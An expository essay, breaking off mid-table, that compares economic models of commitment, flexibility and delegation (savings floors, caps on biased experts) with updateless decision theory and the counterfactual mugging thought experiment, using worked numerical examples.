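# How far economic models of commitment and flexibility apply to updateless agents

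## What is being compared, and why do the two problems look alike?

A person who plans ahead can make a commitment, which settles a later choice in advance, or keep the flexibility to choose later, using what they have learned by then. Economists have formally modeled the wish to commit since 1956. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) worked out which future options a saver should give up when useful news may still arrive.

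Decision theorists have since described updateless agents, which seem to face the same question without a lock or contract. Such an agent picks the plan that scores best by an earlier set of beliefs and keeps to it, whatever it learns later. The exact results already worked out for the saver's problem apply to this agent if the two problems are really the same, but may be bad advice if they are only superficially alike.

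### The saver and the payer

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed a savings account with a small rural bank in the Philippines and offered it to 710 of the bank's clients. Clients who opened the account chose a date or a target sum, and the bank refused withdrawals until the date came or the balance reached the target. They could not change this choice later, except for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so its only added benefit was the restriction itself. Even so, 202 clients signed up, and 167 of them also paid a small fee for a money box whose only key stayed at the bank.

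After twelve months, average balances had grown 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to the offer than in the control group. Some of that may come from the goal each client wrote on a certificate, since labelling money for a purpose can raise saving without any lock. But the survey before the offer suggests a real wish for restraint. Women whose answers showed more impatience about the near future than the distant future were more likely to open the account. The effect was similar for men but not statistically significant.

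A hypothetical client of this kind saves money in January for a school bill in June. The client expects to want the money in April for something that will seem worth it then, and so locks the account.

The agent who pays comes from *Counterfactual Mugging*, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2009. A being called Omega tosses a fair coin. Omega is perfectly honest and is a predictor, meaning a party that acts on a forecast of what the agent would do. In a common later version, if the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads and, if so, gives the agent $1,000. The agent learns of the game only after the toss and will never meet Omega again.

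The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money. A policy specifies what the agent does after each thing it might observe. The agent has a choice only on heads, where it can pay or refuse, so it has two possible policies.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$100 | +$1,000 | ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

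The last column uses the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before it takes some body of information into account. Here the prior gives each side of the coin one half. Ex ante, before the information arrives, paying has an expected value $450 higher than refusing. Ex post, once the agent has seen heads, the tails column no longer counts, and paying loses $100. Nesov's original version has the payment on tails and a prize of $10,000, which raises the ex ante value to $4,950 and changes nothing else.

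An updateful agent chooses each act using its current beliefs, which reflect everything it has learned. After seeing heads, it assigns tails a probability of zero, compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. An updateless agent scores policies by their expected value under one particular prior, called its evaluation prior, and follows the highest-scoring policy even after learning more. If its evaluation prior is the prior it had before the toss, it pays.

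So the client in January and the agent before the toss are in the same position. Each prefers a certain choice at a later moment and can foresee wanting a different one when that moment comes. This is called dynamic inconsistency. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* defines an agent as dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to commit early, it would in some cases strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. Both the saver and the updateful agent facing Omega meet this definition.

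The wiki entry introduces the subject with the kind of problem a saver faces. A person discounts rewards in proportion to the delay, so each reward's value is its dollar amount divided by the number of weeks until it arrives. By this measure, $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks are both worth 100. If both rewards are a year further away, at 53 and 54 weeks, the $100 is worth about 1.9 and the $200 about 3.7, so the person clearly prefers to wait for the $200. When the same rewards are only half a week and a week and a half away, they are worth 200 and about 133, and the person takes the $100, even though nothing has changed except that time has passed.

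In Omega's game, the reversal comes from a change in probability. The agent values a dollar equally before and after the toss, and no reward gets closer, but the probability of tails falls from one half to zero. That alone makes the agent reject a plan it favored before the toss. Discounting at a constant rate would remove the impatient person's reversal but not the updateful agent's. The two problems are therefore alike in structure, since in both an earlier self disagrees with a later one, but this doesn't settle whether the cause of the disagreement matters for the economists' results.

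*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating the recommendation to pay as "cooperating with your past self" instead of building it into the theory of rational choice, because people then find it much less absurd. Nesov's post shows why ordinary commitment alone cannot justify paying. Someone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 for refusing Omega, which would make paying the cheaper option, but the agent in the story never had that chance. An updateless agent acts as though it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make, including those it never had occasion to consider.

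Whether paying is rational remains in dispute. According to a long-standing view in philosophy, a situation can reward irrational people, and their winnings do not show that they chose well. *On Functional Decision Theory* raises this view as an objection to a related theory, whose defenders measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how well the agent fares. The comparison with economics concerns what follows for an agent that does choose by policy, so it does not require settling this dispute.

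### Where updateless decision theory came from

Wei Dai proposed the theory in a LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on 13 August 2009. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, it was named later. Counterfactual mugging was one of the post's worked examples, but in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai gave anthropic reasoning as the original reason for going updateless. Anthropic reasoning concerns what to believe about the world, or one's place in it, given that one exists to observe it.

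In Dai's proposal, the agent is a decision algorithm with known source code. It receives an input, which stands for all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The world is a larger program that calls the algorithm at various points. Other parts of the world may run the same algorithm or an equivalent one, and Omega's forecast does. The agent works out how the whole world-program would run if the algorithm gave each possible output on this input, then picks the output with the best expected result. It never sets the probability of some worlds to zero and rescales the rest, as Bayesian updating on an observation would require. The tails world therefore keeps its original weight in the expected value, and since the agent's answer on heads affects what happens there, the agent pays.

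This first version had a flaw, which Dai fixed in February 2010. The wiki entry illustrates the flaw with another coin toss. Someone tosses the coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. The agent should take $20 in both cases. But an agent that picks one output at a time has to guess what it would have done on the other side. For example, suppose it gives probability r to having taken $10 there, whatever it does here. Then asking for $10 is worth 10r and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − r), so the agent asks for $10 whenever r is above two thirds. Dai fixed this by having the agent choose a whole policy at once, with a choice for each side of the coin. "Always $20" scores 20, "always $10" scores 10, and the two policies that choose differently on each side score 0, so the agent can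 pick the best policy without guessing what it would have done.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the repaired version down compactly. Let f be a policy, that is, a function from inputs to outputs. Let E be a possible history of the world, U(E) its value, and M(f, E) the probability of that history if the agent implements f. The agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all histories E,

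and finds the policy f* for which this is greatest. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X). The calculation of f* uses no input at all, so in principle the agent could do it once and afterwards only look up the answers. An updateful agent would instead wait for X, condition its probabilities on X, and then look for the best single output.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence, because the input X selects its act. Dai's second example shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state a probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a logarithmic score, which rewards high probabilities on what actually happens. The updateless agent chooses the policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing, which is to name the share of red among the balls that remain (5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after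 two). A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same numbers. The two agents act differently in the Omega problem because the payment on tails is a cross-branch payoff, meaning a payoff in one possible world that depends on what the agent would do in another.

### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that computation alone could settle. *Logical Induction* (2016) uses the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Before doing any calculation, an agent can sensibly assign this a probability of one in ten, even though the digit follows from the definition of pi. Uncertainty about a coin toss is empirical, because the agent has to look to learn the result. Standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty, because it treats a reasoner as already knowing everything that follows from what it knows. *Logical Induction*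 offers a partial remedy, in which a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before a slower process of deduction has proved or refuted them.

Updateless agents face logical uncertainty because they have to estimate how programs would behave in order to score their policies. Dai's post assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies these estimates, and called the underlying question an open problem. It is also unclear what counts as learning. If an updateless agent should not change its policy after seeing how a coin landed, should it also disregard the result of its own arithmetic?

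In September 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks for $100. If it had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would have given up the $100 on an even digit. For an agent that has not computed the digit and thinks odd and even equally likely, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as with the coin. Nesov held that the two cases are essentially the same.

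A coin could have landed the other way, but one commenter on the post asked what Omega is supposed to compute if the fact in question is whether 0 is even. There may be no objective answer to what a program would do if a mathematical truth were false. The commenter thought part of the case could be saved, because one can run the program on the input that the digit of pi is odd and get a definite answer about what it would do. Nesov replied that the digit is only one step harder than the coin, because the agent knows it through one identifiable procedure, whereas the evenness of a small number is connected to everything the agent knows.

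Before an agent calculates the millionth digit of pi, agreeing to pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The 2012 post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that an agent that accepts this bet and wants to stay consistent with itself seems bound to keep paying, even once the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. A full description of an updateless agent therefore has to specify how much thinking, as well as how much observation, went into its evaluation prior.

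### The test for carrying a result over

A theorem guarantees its conclusion only where its assumptions hold, so each economic result considered here carries over only if every assumption in its proof has a counterpart in the updateless agent. The counterpart may look different from the original assumption, but it must play the same role in the proof. A result that fails this test may still be true of updateless agents, but it would need a new proof.

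In the savings model of Amador and colleagues, a person learns how urgent present spending is and is then tempted to spend too much. The tension between commitment and flexibility depends on the assumption that only the person's later self knows how urgent the spending is. If an outside party could observe and verify the urgency, a contract could prescribe the right spending for each case, and the tension would disappear.

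Five assumptions of this kind need testing:

1. The earlier self has a known prior. It knows how likely each possible need of the later self is, and no need arises that it had not allowed for.
2. The bias is fixed. Bias means the gap between what the later self wants to do and what the earlier self would want done given the same facts. In the savings model one constant sets its strength, whatever the later self learns.
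3. The later self has private information, which the earlier self lacks and cannot write into a contract.
4. The constraint is binding. Binding is commitment by causal means: it removes options or makes them costly, as the Philippine bank did by refusing withdrawals. An agent can also be committed by prediction, when another party forecasts its policy and acts on the forecast.
5. No one reacts to the commitment. The earlier and the later self are the only players, and no outsider behaves differently because the saver has locked the account.

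## What do the economic models prove about commitment and flexibility?

Amador and colleagues model the saver as two selves who share one income, y. Self-0 makes the plan before either self knows θ, the urgency of present spending. Self-1 learns θ and then divides y between spending now, c, and savings for later, k. A higher θ makes present spending worth more. Both selves know the probability distribution of θ, which has a mean of 1.

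Self-1 maximizes

θU(c) + βW(k),

where U is the value of present spending, W is the value of savings, and β is a number above 0 and at most 1. Both U and W rise with the amount, but ever more slowly. Self-0 maximizes

E[θU(c) + W(k)],

where E is the average over the possible values of θ. The selves agree about how much θ matters. They disagree only because β shrinks the value self-1 puts on savings, so 1 − β measures the strength of the temptation, which is the bias in this model.

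Self-0 commits by binding self-1, ruling out some of the combinations of c and k that the income allows. Self-1 then picks its favorite from the rest. If β is 1, the selves want the same thing and self-0 should rule out nothing. If θ could take only one value, self-0 should leave a single combination. The choice is hard when β is below 1 and self-0 doesn't know what θ will be.

To find the best set of options, Amador and colleagues restate the problem as one between a principal and an agent. Self-0, the principal, writes down one combination, c(θ) and k(θ), for each θ. Self-1, the agent, reports a θ and receives the matching combination. The plan must meet two constraints:

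- For every true θ and every other value θ′, θU(c(θ)) + βW(k(θ)) ≥ θU(c(θ′)) + βW(k(θ′)). Self-1 then never gains from a false report.
- For every θ, c(θ) + k(θ) ≤ y. Self-0 therefore cannot take money from a state with low need to pay for one with high need.

Dividing self-1's objective by β gives (θ/β)U(c) + W(k) and doesn't change self-1's choices. So self-1 with need θ chooses exactly as self-0 would with need θ/β. For example, if β is 0.8, self-1 with a need of 1 chooses as self-0 would with a need of 1.25.

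### Two possible needs

When θ has only two possible values, θ_low and θ_high, the problem has a complete solution, which depends on a critical value β* between θ_low/θ_high and 1. If β is at least β*, self-0 can get its first best, the plan it would choose if it could see θ for itself. If β is between θ_low/θ_high and β*, self-0 should still offer two combinations, but it has to allow more present spending than it would like. If β is at or below θ_low/θ_high, self-0 should offer only one combination.

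A constructed example puts numbers on this. Let U and W be natural logarithms, let income be 1, and let θ be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Self-0 would like to spend θ/(1 + θ), which is 0.333 when the need is low and 0.6 when it is high. A self-1 with no restrictions would spend θ/(θ + β). The critical value β* is the point at which a low-need self-1 is indifferent between the two first-best combinations:

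β* = 0.5 × (ln 0.6 − ln 0.333) / (ln 0.667 − ln 0.4) = 0.5 × 0.588 / 0.511 ≈ 0.575.

The ratio θ_low/θ_high is 1/3. The table takes one value of β from each range.

| β | Best plan: spending at low and high need | Free choice: spending at low and high need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.333 and 0.600 (first best) | 0.417 and 0.682 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 0.500 and 0.750 |
| 0.3 | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0.625 and 0.833 |

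At β = 0.7, self-0 gets everything it wants by offering only two combinations. A low-need self-1 would like to spend 0.417, but when it can spend only 0.333 or 0.6, it prefers 0.333.

At β = 0.5, the same menu fails. A low-need self-1 values a combination by ½ ln c + ½ ln k, so it picks whichever has the larger product of c and k. The product is 0.222 for the combination meant for it and 0.24 for the other, so it claims a high need. To prevent this, self-0 has to make the two combinations equally attractive to the low-need self-1. It loses least by letting spending rise to 0.375 for low need and 0.625 for high need. Its expected value is then −1.323, only slightly below the first best of −1.319. This menu is better for self-0 than complete commitment to a single combination (−1.386), which is better than free choice (−1.429).

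When β is below 1/3, a self-1 with low need behaves like a self-0 with a need above 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5, which is higher than any need in the model. Self-0 would then lose more than it gained by letting spending depend on self-1's choices, so it fixes spending at 0.5.

### A range of needs

Savers rarely face just two levels of need. When θ can take any value in an interval, no plan achieves the first best for any β below 1, because neighboring needs differ too little to keep self-1 from exaggerating. Amador and colleagues prove that the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings, or floor. Every self-1 whose need is above some threshold θp gets the same combination of spending and saving, which economists call bunching.

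The reason lies in the exaggeration. Let θ_max be the highest possible need. A self-1 with a need above β × θ_max wants to spend more than self-0 would want at any need whatever. If the plan gave such a self-1 more to spend the greater its need, it would only lead further into overspending, so self-0 loses nothing by cutting off the top options. The best threshold is lower still. When it lies strictly inside the interval, it satisfies

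θp/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θp].

The left side is the need that self-1 acts on at the threshold, and the right side is the average true need in the cases where the floor binds. So self-0 sets the floor at the savings level it would choose if it knew only that the need was at least θp.

As a constructed example, suppose θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, with β = 0.8 and logarithmic values as before. The average need above θp is (θp + 1.5)/2, so the equation gives θp = 1. Self-1 must save at least 0.444 of its income, and this floor binds in half of all cases. A stronger temptation, meaning a lower β, raises the floor. At β = 0.5, the threshold reaches the bottom of the range and self-0 removes all choice, although the same β still allowed a menu when there were only two possible needs.

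A floor may still need other restrictions alongside it. Whether it is enough depends on the function

G(θ) = F(θ) + θ(1 − β)f(θ),

where F(θ) is the probability that the need is at most θ, and f(θ) is the probability density at θ. Amador and colleagues prove that a floor, with complete freedom above it, is the best plan if and only if G increases all the way up to θp. Their proof puts a price on the income limit at each level of need. For the floor to be optimal, the prices added up from the lowest need to θ must equal G(θ). Prices cannot be negative, so G cannot fall.

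If the density is smooth, the condition becomes θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β). At β = 0.8 the right side is −6, so the density may fall by up to about 6 percent for each 1 percent rise in need. Any density that never falls satisfies the condition, and almost every density satisfies it when temptation is weak.

The *Supplement to "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) shows that a simple floor is no longer the best plan when the density falls faster. Suppose self-0 removes a small interval of spending levels from the middle of the menu. A self-1 who would have chosen a level inside the gap moves to one of its ends. Self-0 gains from those who move down and loses from those who move up. When the density falls steeply, more of them are near the lower end and move down, so self-0 gains overall.

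The proof of bunching also assumes that there is a highest possible need. Amador and colleagues give the example of a Pareto distribution, whose tail falls off as a power of θ and has no upper limit. At β = 0.8, self-0 should leave self-1 completely free if the exponent of the tail is below 5 and should allow only one combination if it is 5 or more. A small difference in beliefs about extreme needs can therefore change the advice from no commitment to total commitment.

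The results depend less on other parts of the setup. An earlier version of the paper extends them to any finite number of periods, provided that the need in each period is independent of the need in the period before (persistent needs raise a separate question about which prior to use). Another extension lets self-1 resist temptation at a cost, with both β and that cost varying at random. The best plan still always includes a floor, and it consists only of a floor if a modified distribution meets a similar condition. The source of the disagreement makes no difference, since the same equations describe citizens who limit a government that overvalues public spending and parents who set a minimum amount of schooling for a child.

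### When waste is worth paying for

In the examples so far, self-1 always spends or saves its whole income. Economists call it money burning when a plan wastes some of that income. Both selves would rather have the money, but burning some can make a combination of spending and saving unattractive to a self-1 that self-0 did not intend it for.

Burning income never helps when there are two possible needs, but it can when there are three. An example is the earlier constructed case with β = 0.6, where the first best is attainable for the needs 0.5 and 1.5, with a very rare middle need of 0.7 added. If self-0 offers only the two existing combinations, the middle-need self-1 chooses to spend 0.6, though self-0 would want it to spend 0.412. Self-0 would like to add a combination with lower spending, but any such combination that uses the whole income and tempts the middle-need self-1 away from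 0.6 also tempts the low-need self-1 away from 0.333, and low needs are common. As the middle need becomes vanishingly rare, the best combination to add has spending of about 0.563 and savings of about 0.431. Burning the other 0.6 percent of income keeps the low-need self-1 from switching to this combination, and that income is lost only in the rare middle case.

The supplement gives exact conditions for this to work when the middle need is rare. In its numerical example, with needs of 0.8, 1 and 1.6, β = 0.7 and U(c) = −1/c, burning is worthwhile only when the middle need is common enough. With a continuous range of needs, an increasing G rules out burning.

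Later work looks at waste in organizations. Amador and Bagwell (2020), in *Money burning in the theory of delegation*, derive sufficient conditions for the best contract to include waste. Ambrus and Egorov (2017), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, find that waste is more likely when the principal is more sensitive to the action than the agent is. They connect this with the impression that large organizations are more bureaucratic.

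### Delegating to a biased expert

The second family of models has two separate people, a principal who needs a decision that fits the circumstances and an agent who knows the circumstances but is biased in one direction. Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study a principal who cannot commit to payments that depend on the decision. The principal can only choose which options to leave open to the agent, called the delegation set. Alonso and Matouschek show that the best delegation set is a single interval when the principal's and agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned.

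In the standard example, the state θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants the decision to equal θ, and the agent wants it to equal θ + b, where the bias b is positive and below one half. Each loses the square of the distance between the decision and their own ideal.

Anesi and Seidmann (2009) recount in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that the principal's best rule is a cap at 1 − b. A cap at a binds whenever θ + b exceeds a, which happens in all states above a − b. The average of those states is (1 + a − b)/2, and the principal wants the capped decision to equal that average. Solving a = (1 + a − b)/2 gives a = 1 − b.

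The expected loss has two parts. In states below 1 − 2b, the agent chooses its own ideal decision and the principal loses b², which contributes b²(1 − 2b). In the remaining states, the decision is 1 − b, which ranges from b above the principal's ideal to b below it and contributes 2b³/3. The total is b² − 4b³/3. Under full discretion, the principal would lose b² in every state. With no discretion, the principal picks 1/2, and the expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

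| Bias b | Cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |

Full discretion is worse than no discretion once b exceeds about 0.29. The cap does better than both for every b below 1/2. At b = 1/2, the loss under the cap reaches 1/12 and delegation no longer has any value.

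The cap on an expert in this model and the floor in the savings model come from the same mathematical result. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives conditions for a cap to be optimal when the bias b(θ) may vary with the state. The main one is that f(θ) plus the slope of B(θ)f(θ) must be positive, where B(θ) = b(θ)/(1 + b′(θ)). Self-1 acts on a need of θ/β instead of θ, so its bias is θ(1 − β)/β. This gives B(θ) = (1 − β)θ, and the condition is then exactly that G must increase. The same substitution turns the paper's equation for the cap, θ + b(θ) = E[θ of at least this size], into the equation for θp.

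### Two rules of thumb and their exceptions

Political scientists and economists often summarize the delegation model in two principles. One is the ally principle, which has two versions: a principal does better with a less biased agent, and a principal should give a less biased agent more discretion. Both versions hold in the uniform example, because a smaller b lowers the loss and raises the cap.

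According to the uncertainty principle, delegation becomes more valuable, and discretion should widen, as the agent's information becomes more valuable. If the states spread over an interval of length L instead of 1, with the same midpoint, the principal's loss is L²/12 without delegation and b² − 4b³/(3L) with the best cap. At b = 0.25, increasing L from 1 to 2 raises the gain from delegating from 0.042 to 0.281, and the share of states in which the agent decides freely from one half to three quarters. The principal's loss with the best cap also rises, but by much less than it would without delegation.

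Neither principle is a general law. Anesi and Seidmann replace the continuous range of states in the uniform example with a finite number of equally likely, evenly spaced states, and keep everything else the same. Suppose there are four states, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. With a bias of at most 1/6, the principal can get its ideal decision in every state, as the saver could with two needs and a β above β*. With a bias b between 1/3 and 1/2, the best delegation set has three options: b/2, 3b/2 and b/2 + 2/3. At b = 0.40 these are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.87, and at b = 0.44 they are 0.22, 0.66 and 0.89. A small rise in bias thus raises every option slightly without reducing their number, so the discretion version of the ally principle fails, though the principal still prefers the less biased agent. In a revised version of the paper, Anesi and Seidmann (2011) add that the variance of the agent's decisions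 may even grow with the bias.

The uncertainty principle holds in this setting if the range of states widens evenly on both sides. It can fail if the range stays fixed and the extreme states become more likely. In an example with three states, shifting probability to the two extremes lowers the value of delegation if the middle state is likely enough and the bias is small enough. As the number of equally likely states grows, the best delegation set approaches the ordinary cap, so the continuous model's error depends on how coarse the states are.

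A better-informed agent can also be worse for the principal. With four states and b = 0.4, consider an agent that cannot tell state 0 from state 1/3. The principal can offer this agent just 0.267 and 0.867. The principal's average loss over the two lowest states is then 0.038, compared with 0.056 under the best menu for a fully informed agent, and nothing changes in the higher states. The shorter menu would not work with the fully informed agent, which would choose 0.867 in state 1/3. Anesi and Seidmann prove that in the continuous uniform example too, whenever delegation is worthwhile, the principal does better with some less informed agent than with a fully informed one.

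*Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent* (Semenov 2012) models an agent who may have learned nothing about the state. The agent is biased toward lower decisions than the principal wants, so the basic rule is a floor. An uninformed agent wants the decision that matches the average state, which is too low for the principal. The principal may therefore forbid a range of decisions around it so that the agent chooses a higher one. Both principles hold when the bias is small or large. At a medium bias, the principal allows an interval of high decisions and one separate low decision, which together span a wider range than an informed agent would get.

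Even the appointment version of the ally principle can fail when learning takes effort. Ball and Gao let the agent choose how much effort to put into learning the state. The principal can encourage effort by removing the option that an agent who learned nothing would want most. If the agent is unbiased, that option is also the principal's favorite, so removing it hurts both. If the agent is slightly biased, the principal can remove the agent's favorite and keep its own. For a small bias, this gain is proportional to the bias, while the damage to informed decisions is proportional to its square. In the uniform example with one family of learning costs, the principal's preferred bias can be as high as 0.045, which is well below the 0.5 at which delegation stops being worthwhile.

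The principal may also be unsure how biased the agent is. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that a single cap for all agents remains optimal if the principal's utility is concave enough, that is, if large errors are sufficiently worse than small ones. With less concavity, the principal may do better by offering different terms of discretion and letting agents choose among them.

### What each result needs

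In the basic models, the agent sees the state before it chooses, so only the planner's prior matters. The agent's prior matters when the agent may have to choose without knowing the state. Semenov and Ball and Gao study such agents and assume that the agent and the planner share one prior. All the results assume private information, a binding constraint and no reaction from outsiders, and some require more further assumptions than others.

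| Result | What it needs beyond the shared core | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Self-0 gets its first best from a menu | Needs that are clearly separate, and weak temptation | A continuous range of needs |
| A floor is always part of the best savings plan | A highest possible need, and a bias toward spending at the top | Some distributions with no highest need |
| A floor is the whole plan | The exact β and a distribution for which G increases | A density that falls too steeply |
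| A cap at 1 − b is best | An informed agent, a constant bias, a uniform state and quadratic losses | Finitely many states, or an agent that may be uninformed |
| Less bias, more discretion | A continuous range of states and an agent already informed | Finitely many states, or a medium bias when the agent may be uninformed |
| Riskier states, more value in delegating | States that spread out evenly | Some shifts of probability toward the extremes |

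The case for the floor is most robust for needs above β × θ_max, where bunching leaves self-0 at least as well off in every state. To justify this part of the floor, self-0 must know only the highest possible need and the strength of the temptation, and no probabilities. Amador and colleagues extend the argument to much more general preferences, as long as a higher need always makes both selves favor spending more and self-1 favors spending more than self-0 does at the highest need. In the constructed uniform case, the argument justifies bunching above a need of 1.2. Lowering that threshold to 1 benefits self-0 only on average, so self-0 has to trust its prior to do it.

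The proofs also add up self-0's value state by state, with each term depending only on what self-1 does in that state, but the floor theorem can still hold when there are cross-branch payoffs. Amador and colleagues include an application with a similar link between people. Each person gets θU(c) + βW(k) from their own choices, plus (1 − β) times the population average of W(k), as when neighbors enjoy the look of each other's houses. Individuals ignore their effect on the average, and a planner who counts it maximizes the average of θU(c) + W(k), which is exactly self-0's objective. If we reread the people as possible states of one agent, the average becomes a cross-branch payoff, and the theorem still holds. This result depends on the special form of the link, in which every state benefits equally from savings in any other state, in proportion to that other state's probability.

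## Does an updateless agent face a trade-off between bias and information?

The saver faces a trade-off because their later self will want something different but will also know something the saver doesn't yet know. The savings model assumes both conditions, but the definition of an updateless agent includes neither. Whether such an agent faces the same trade-off therefore depends on the problems it encounters and on how much of its policy it can work out in advance.

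### Where the bias comes from

Suppose that the payoff in each world depends only on what the agent does in that world. Let p(o) be the prior probability of an observation o, and let π(o) be the act that the policy π prescribes after it. The ex ante value of the policy is then

V(π) = Σ p(o) × E[u(π(o)) | o], summed over all observations o,

where E[u(a) | o] is the average payoff of act a across the worlds in which the agent observes o. Each term contains only one act, so the agent can find the best policy by finding the best act for each observation separately. Multiplying a term by p(o) doesn't change which act is best. An updateful agent that has seen o picks the same act, because it also maximizes E[u(a) | o]. The best plan and the best updated act therefore coincide, and the bias is zero. This is why Dai's updateless agent and an ordinary Bayesian named the same probabilities for the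 urn.

The argument assumes that both selves share a prior and a utility function, and that no act uses up something another act needs. It also fails if there are cross-branch payoffs, because the average payoff after o then depends on the whole policy. Suppose the agent considers switching its act after o. Write Δ(o) for the resulting change in average payoff where it observes o, and Δ(o′) for the change where it observes something else, o′. The change in ex ante value, divided by p(o), is

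Δ(o) + Σ [p(o′)/p(o)] × Δ(o′), summed over all other observations o′.

An updateful agent that has seen o counts only Δ(o), while its earlier self counts the whole expression. The updateful agent's bias is the sum it leaves out, measured in units of payoff. In Omega's game, paying instead of refusing changes the payoff by −$100 on heads and by +$1,000 on tails. The prior odds are even, so the whole expression is −$100 + $1,000 = $900. After seeing heads, the updateful agent counts only the −$100, so its bias is $1,000.

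*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives two conditions for an updateless agent to act as if it had updated. Its choice in one branch must have a negligible effect on the expected value of the other branches and on the probability of each branch. The second condition covers a kind of bias that the formula above leaves out. Suppose a donor gives $500 only to agents it predicts will later hand back $100. An agent that already has the $500 loses money by handing any of it back, and doing so changes no payoff in the branch where it received nothing. But a policy of handing back $100 makes the gift certain, so it is worth $400 ex ante, while a policy of keeping everything is worth nothing.

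The bias also depends on how the predictor reasons. In another example from Demski and colleagues, the coin is weighted to an unknown degree, and the agent sees some trial tosses before the real one. It can lose $10 on heads or gain $100 on tails. Suppose Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same trial tosses. The agent should estimate the chance of heads from the trials and pay only if it is below 10/11, where the expected loss equals the expected gain.

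Now suppose Omega averages over all the trial tosses the agent might have seen, and gives the prize with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. The agent should then pay even if heads was almost certain given the trials. Let q be the prior probability of the trial tosses it saw. Paying after seeing them raises the agent's overall chance of paying by q. This is worth $50 × q, because tails has a prior probability of one half, while the expected cost is at most $10 × q. The updateless agent therefore uses the trial evidence exactly when Omega does.

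### How strong the bias is

For a closer comparison with the saver, imagine a later self that has seen heads but still counts the tails branch at a fraction λ of its prior weight. With λ = 0 it is updateful, and with λ = 1 it chooses as an updateless agent would. It pays Omega if

−100 + λ × 1,000 > 0,

so it pays only if λ exceeds 0.1. This later self is a constructed device, but the idea that a person might give some weight to other branches isn't strange. Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of updateless choice as a utilitarian concern for all of one's possible selves.

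The weight needed for payment changes with the details of the game. The other rows of this constructed table each change one detail.

| Game | Cost on heads | Expected gain on tails from being a payer | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, perfect predictor | $100 | $1,000 | 0.1 |
| Nesov's original prize | $100 | $10,000 | 0.01 |
| Heads has a prior probability of 0.9 | $100 | $1,000 | 0.9 |
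| Omega predicts correctly 60 percent of the time | $100 | $200 | 0.5 |

In the last row, a payer receives the prize with probability 0.6 and a refuser with probability 0.4, so being a payer adds only $200 to the expected payoff on tails.

λ plays a role similar to β. One shrinks the value of the other branch and the other shrinks the value of savings, and in both cases the selves agree when the number is 1. But Amador and colleagues require β to be above zero, so their tempted self always cares somewhat about the future. An updateful agent gives no weight at all to a branch it has ruled out.

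A constant β also pushes self-1 toward spending every time. A constant λ has no consistent effect, because the bias is 1 − λ times the cross-branch terms, which depend on who is predicting what. These terms are zero for most observations, and their sign can change. If handing over $100 on heads earned the agent $150 back, and Omega gave $1,000 on tails to agents that would decline this trade, the updateful agent would hand over money too often instead of too rarely.

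The assumption of a fixed bias therefore holds only in special families of problems, such as the application with neighbors, where the benefit each person ignored was always the same fraction of the value of savings.

A single λ also simplifies how an agent can fall between the extremes. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless choice under logical uncertainty, points out that an agent can update on some kinds of information and not others. One agent might update on arithmetic but not on coin flips, and another might do the reverse. Neither is more updateless than the other, so no single number describes the difference between them.

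### What commitment costs

Bias alone doesn't create a trade-off. In Amador and colleagues' model, commitment has a downside for the saver only because no contract can depend on their true need. If the need were verifiable, self-0 would get its ex ante optimum however strong the temptation.

Omega's game can be extended so that the agent needs information. Four months in five are ordinary, and paying in them costs the agent $100. In the other fifth of months, an urgent bill makes paying as bad as losing $2,000. The agent learns which kind of month it is when Omega asks for the money. On tails, Omega gives $1,000 if the agent would have paid on heads in the same kind of month.

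| Policy on heads | Expected value in an ordinary month | Expected value in an urgent month | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
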